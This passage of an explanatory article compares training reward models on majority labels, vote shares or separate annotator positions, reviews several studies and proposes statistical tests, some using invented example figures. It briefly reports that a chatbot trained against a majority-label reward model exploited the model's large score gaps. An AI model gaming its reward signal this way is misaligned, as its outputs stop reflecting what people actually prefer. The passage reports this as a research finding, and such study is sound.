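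The confidence figures cover only mistakes, though, which makes any model seem overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model that is 70% confident about each post in a set will get 30% of them wrong, and it will have been 70% confident about those too. Comparing the versions is more useful, but a better test would check confidence against accuracy on all the boundary posts. The version with separate outputs may also be less confident about every post, which would not help a moderator find the difficult ones.

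Measuring accuracy against the majority label puts models that keep dissent at a disadvantage, because correctly predicting a minority annotator's view doesn't raise their score. Every boundary post has a 2–1 vote, so one of its own three annotators, picked at random, would match the majority label only 67% of the time. Even allowing for this, separate outputs performed poorly. On boundary posts with "offensive" as the majority label, accuracy was 24.5% with separate outputs, compared with 45.4% with majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging 106 outputs at the end may remove the minority views that the model had learned, and that a jury with chosen members would be a stronger test.

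Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether the disputes came from careless reading. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who labeled a boundary post differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. These annotators probably read the same passage but drew the line between labels in different places. However, two people can highlight the same slur while one misses that it is part of a joke or quotation. The team accepts that some 2–1 votes may be misreadings, which three annotators can't rule out without repeating the annotation. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of models, and the team presents its relevance to reward models as a hypothesis.

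### Where merging does as well or better

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) found no clear accuracy gain from keeping disagreement. Three native speakers each of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic judged whether YouTube comments in their dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the 6,731 comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models to predict the majority label, the vote shares or each annotator's label separately. In all 16 comparisons with majority-label training, the difference in F1, a measure of accuracy that weighs both classes equally, was too small to distinguish from zero.

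Label noise doesn't seem to explain why learning from dissent didn't help the models predict the majority. Two annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments, while an annotator who saw a comment again contradicted their own earlier label only 6.6% of the time. If the 96 repeated comments were typical, roughly 70% of the disagreement was persistent dissent that the models could learn from.

Keeping dissent brought the predictions slightly closer to the annotators' votes. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with vote shares and 23.5 with separate outputs. But the reduction was statistically clear in only four of the 16 comparisons, and one comparison showed a clear increase. Training on vote shares mostly moved predictions toward 50%, which narrowed the gap on split comments but widened it on unanimous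 ones. A developer who cares about both kinds of comment may therefore gain little.

No method reliably found the disputed comments. On a measure where 0.5 means guessing, the Arabic models scored between 0.58 and 0.67, and a simple word-counting method scored about 0.6. But the disputed label is itself very noisy because each comment got only three votes. If 80% of people would call a comment sexist, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time and split the other 48%, so whether the comment counts as disputed depends on which three people happened to label it.

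Fang and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison because they tested reward models. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model on majority labels and on vote shares, then measured accuracy on two standard tests.

| Training data | Test | Majority labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 77.7% | 79.4% |
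| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.3% | 60.9% |

Majority labels won by four points in one case and lost by one or two in the others, so neither approach was consistently better. Both sets of reward models were also about equally good at picking the best of several answers. A developer who tested only the reward models' accuracy would have missed the difference, which appeared when the team used them to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The model trained on majority labels soon failed in the same way as the plain Gaussian one. A plausible reason is that majority labels train the reward model to be certain about pairs on which annotators split 55 to 45, which gives the chatbot large score gaps to exploit.

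An earlier paper, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted annotators into clusters and got close to a null result. A single reward model for 21 workers predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, while separate models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three were barely better than chance, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

Other studies favor keeping disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, and its models of these groups outperformed both majority vote and models of individual annotators. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a method that builds each user's reward from shared components predicted preferences with 10–15% better ranking accuracy than a single reward model, using fewer than ten answers from a new user. A separate reward model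 for each user did poorly because it couldn't learn from other users. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers the detection of arguments with an unstated premise. Training on vote shares raised the proportion of implicit cases found from 61% to 71%, but the training objective also changed, so the vote shares may not account for the whole gain.

Reward models that average annotators' positions tend to do well on tests with one correct label per case, such as RewardBench, while models that keep dissent tend to do well on tests of what particular people prefer. The choice of test can therefore largely determine which model scores higher, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

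### Building a fair comparison

The main baseline should be a single-score reward model trained on vote shares, because a model trained on majority labels is too easy to beat if averaging already recovers most of what majority voting loses. Adding the majority-label model as a second baseline takes little extra work.

The test also needs a control in which the developer assigns annotators to positions at random, keeps the group sizes the same, and trains as usual. If these random positions do as well as the real ones, the benefit came from having several reward functions rather than from the positions themselves. All the systems should start from the same language model and see the same number of examples per pass, as in the image experiment. The developer should repeat the training several times and hold out whole prompts for testing, because two pairs of answers to one prompt are too similar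 to count as separate cases.

To measure agreement with each position, the developer asks people who hold it to judge new pairs of answers, then counts how often each system prefers the answer they chose. Pairs in which one answer is plainly better are of little use, because people of every position will choose it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a good example to follow, with paired answers that are equal in general quality and differ only in how well they fit a user's needs. A reward function trained for one position has a built-in advantage on this measure over a single score meant to represent everyone. The measure shows whether the system has learned the position, but the developer still has to check whether anyone gets better answers.

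As with pairwise calibration, predicted vote shares should match real ones, but testing this requires many votes per case. If the true split is 70/30, the split in a panel of four will have a root-mean-square error of about 23 points, since √(0.7 × 0.3/4) = 0.23. Even a perfect model would score badly against such a panel. With 50 votes per case, the error falls to 6.5 points.

Once the developer has trained a full AI system with each reward model and its rules, holders of each position judge whether its answers are acceptable. The lowest acceptance rate matters most, but when the groups are small it tends to fall below the true rate. Suppose holders of each of five positions would accept 70% of answers, and the developer collects 100 judgments per position. The lowest of the five measured rates will average about 65% by chance. To avoid this, the developer can use half the judgments to identify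 the worst-served position and the other half to measure its acceptance rate.

The test should measure factual accuracy on questions with checkable answers, especially ones where many annotators share a misconception. Ali and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. Models trained on every rating averaged 41.1%, and models trained on majority labels averaged 40.0%. But one of the seven models produced most of that gap, and majority labels did better in three, so testing a single model could have supported either conclusion.

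**Cost per usable judgment** is the total payment to annotators divided by the number of judgments that survive the checks for error and ambiguity. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000, or roughly $1.10 for each answer that someone rated on all five qualities. They removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, so a budget based on the number of recruits would have been too optimistic.

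Here is how the results might look for the college assistant. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Majority labels | Vote shares | Named positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "cost comes first" | 54% | 56% | 71% | 57% |
| Typical error in predicted splits | 19 points | 8 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| Answers acceptable to the majority position | 84% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
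| Answers acceptable to "cost comes first", the worst-served position | 58% | 61% | 72% | 62% |
| Correct on factual items | 91% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Cost per usable judgment | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.79 for each added one | – |

The cost estimate is based on 10,000 quick votes at 50 cents each. For the named positions, the developer also buys 2,000 judgments with written reasons and 500 repeats, all at a dollar each. If 1,400 of the 2,000 judgments pass the checks, each passing judgment costs $2,500/1,400 = $1.79.

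The important comparison is between 61% and 72%. When two systems answer the same n cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(d/n),

where d is the share of cases in which only one of the two answers is acceptable. With 600 judgments and a d of 20%, the margin is 3.6 points, so an 11-point gain is clear. The random positions gain only one point over vote shares, which suggests that the content of the real positions made the difference. The majority position loses a point, too little to detect. On these numbers, it would be hard to justify merging judgments on questions about paying for college.

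### Checking stored dissents against later votes

Those measures cover positions that affect the system now. A dissent that a developer stores for later needs to be tested over time, as in the studies that followed court dissents for decades.

The developer first freezes the stored dissents, so that nobody can add or reword one after seeing how opinion has moved. They also draw a comparison group of random minority votes from the same dataset, including votes that never went through the checks. The two groups should match on topic and on the size of the original split. A year later, a new panel of the same size, recruited in the same way, judges all the cases without seeing the old votes. The developer then counts how many minority choices in each group have become the majority view.

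The count would mean very little without the comparison group. Suppose opinion on a question stays at 60/40, and two panels of 25 people vote on it a year apart. Each panel has a 15% chance of producing a majority for the less popular answer, so the two panels will disagree 26% of the time. A quarter of the dissents on such questions would seem to have predicted a change in opinion, even though opinion had stayed the same.

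In an invented example, a developer freezes a set of 400 stored dissents and another of 400 random minority votes. A year later, 48 of the stored dissents (12%) and 28 of the random votes (7%) match the new majority. The difference is five percentage points, with a margin of error of about four if every case is independent. The stored dissents include 20 more reversals than the random votes. If each detailed record cost $5, the 400 records cost $2,000, or $100 per extra reversal.

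The cases probably aren't independent, because one position can account for many dissents. If the 400 dissents come from 20 positions with 20 cases each, and outcomes within a position have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 60 independent cases. The margin then grows to nearly nine points, and the result is no longer clear. Spreading the same 400 dissents over 100 positions would reduce the margin to about five points. A developer planning this test should follow many positions and only a few cases from each.

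A new vote also reveals the new majority whether or not anyone kept the old dissent. Keeping the dissent is worthwhile if it helps the developer choose which cases to put to a new vote, or if its reasons improve the new rule. The 20 extra reversals measure the first benefit. To measure the second, the developer should count how often reviewers adopt a stored reason when they rewrite a rule. By the earlier estimate, the Supreme Court has done the equivalent for about three dissents in 1,000.

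Asking some of the original annotators again would also help. If they vote as they did before and only the new panel differs, the change came from who was asked. Court majorities have often changed this way when new justices arrived.

### Results that would count against keeping dissent

If named positions did only as well as vote shares for the worst-served position, that would be the strongest evidence for merging. The developer would have paid for reasons, repeats and rules without giving anyone more acceptable answers. If the real positions did only as well as random ones, that would be almost as damaging to the case for keeping positions separate, because it would mean the labels contain no information the system can use.

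If factual accuracy clearly drops, the developer should first check whether the rule is faulty, since no position should decide a question that evidence can settle. If correcting the rule doesn't restore accuracy, the developer should merge judgments on the topics where it dropped.

If the test over time shows that stored dissents match later majorities no more often than random minority votes do, and reviewers never use the recorded reasons, the developer should stop keeping detailed records for possible later use. A vote count would be enough. That result wouldn't be a reason to drop a position that already governs some cases. Students who need financial aid may always be a minority of the college assistant's users, but advice about deadlines is still useful to them.

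A tie counts as evidence only if the test could have found a difference. With 50 judgments and a d of 20%, the margin of error is 12 points, so a system could serve a minority much better without the test detecting it. Before starting, the developer should choose the smallest worthwhile improvement. At that d, they would need about 630 independent judgments from people who hold the position to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement.
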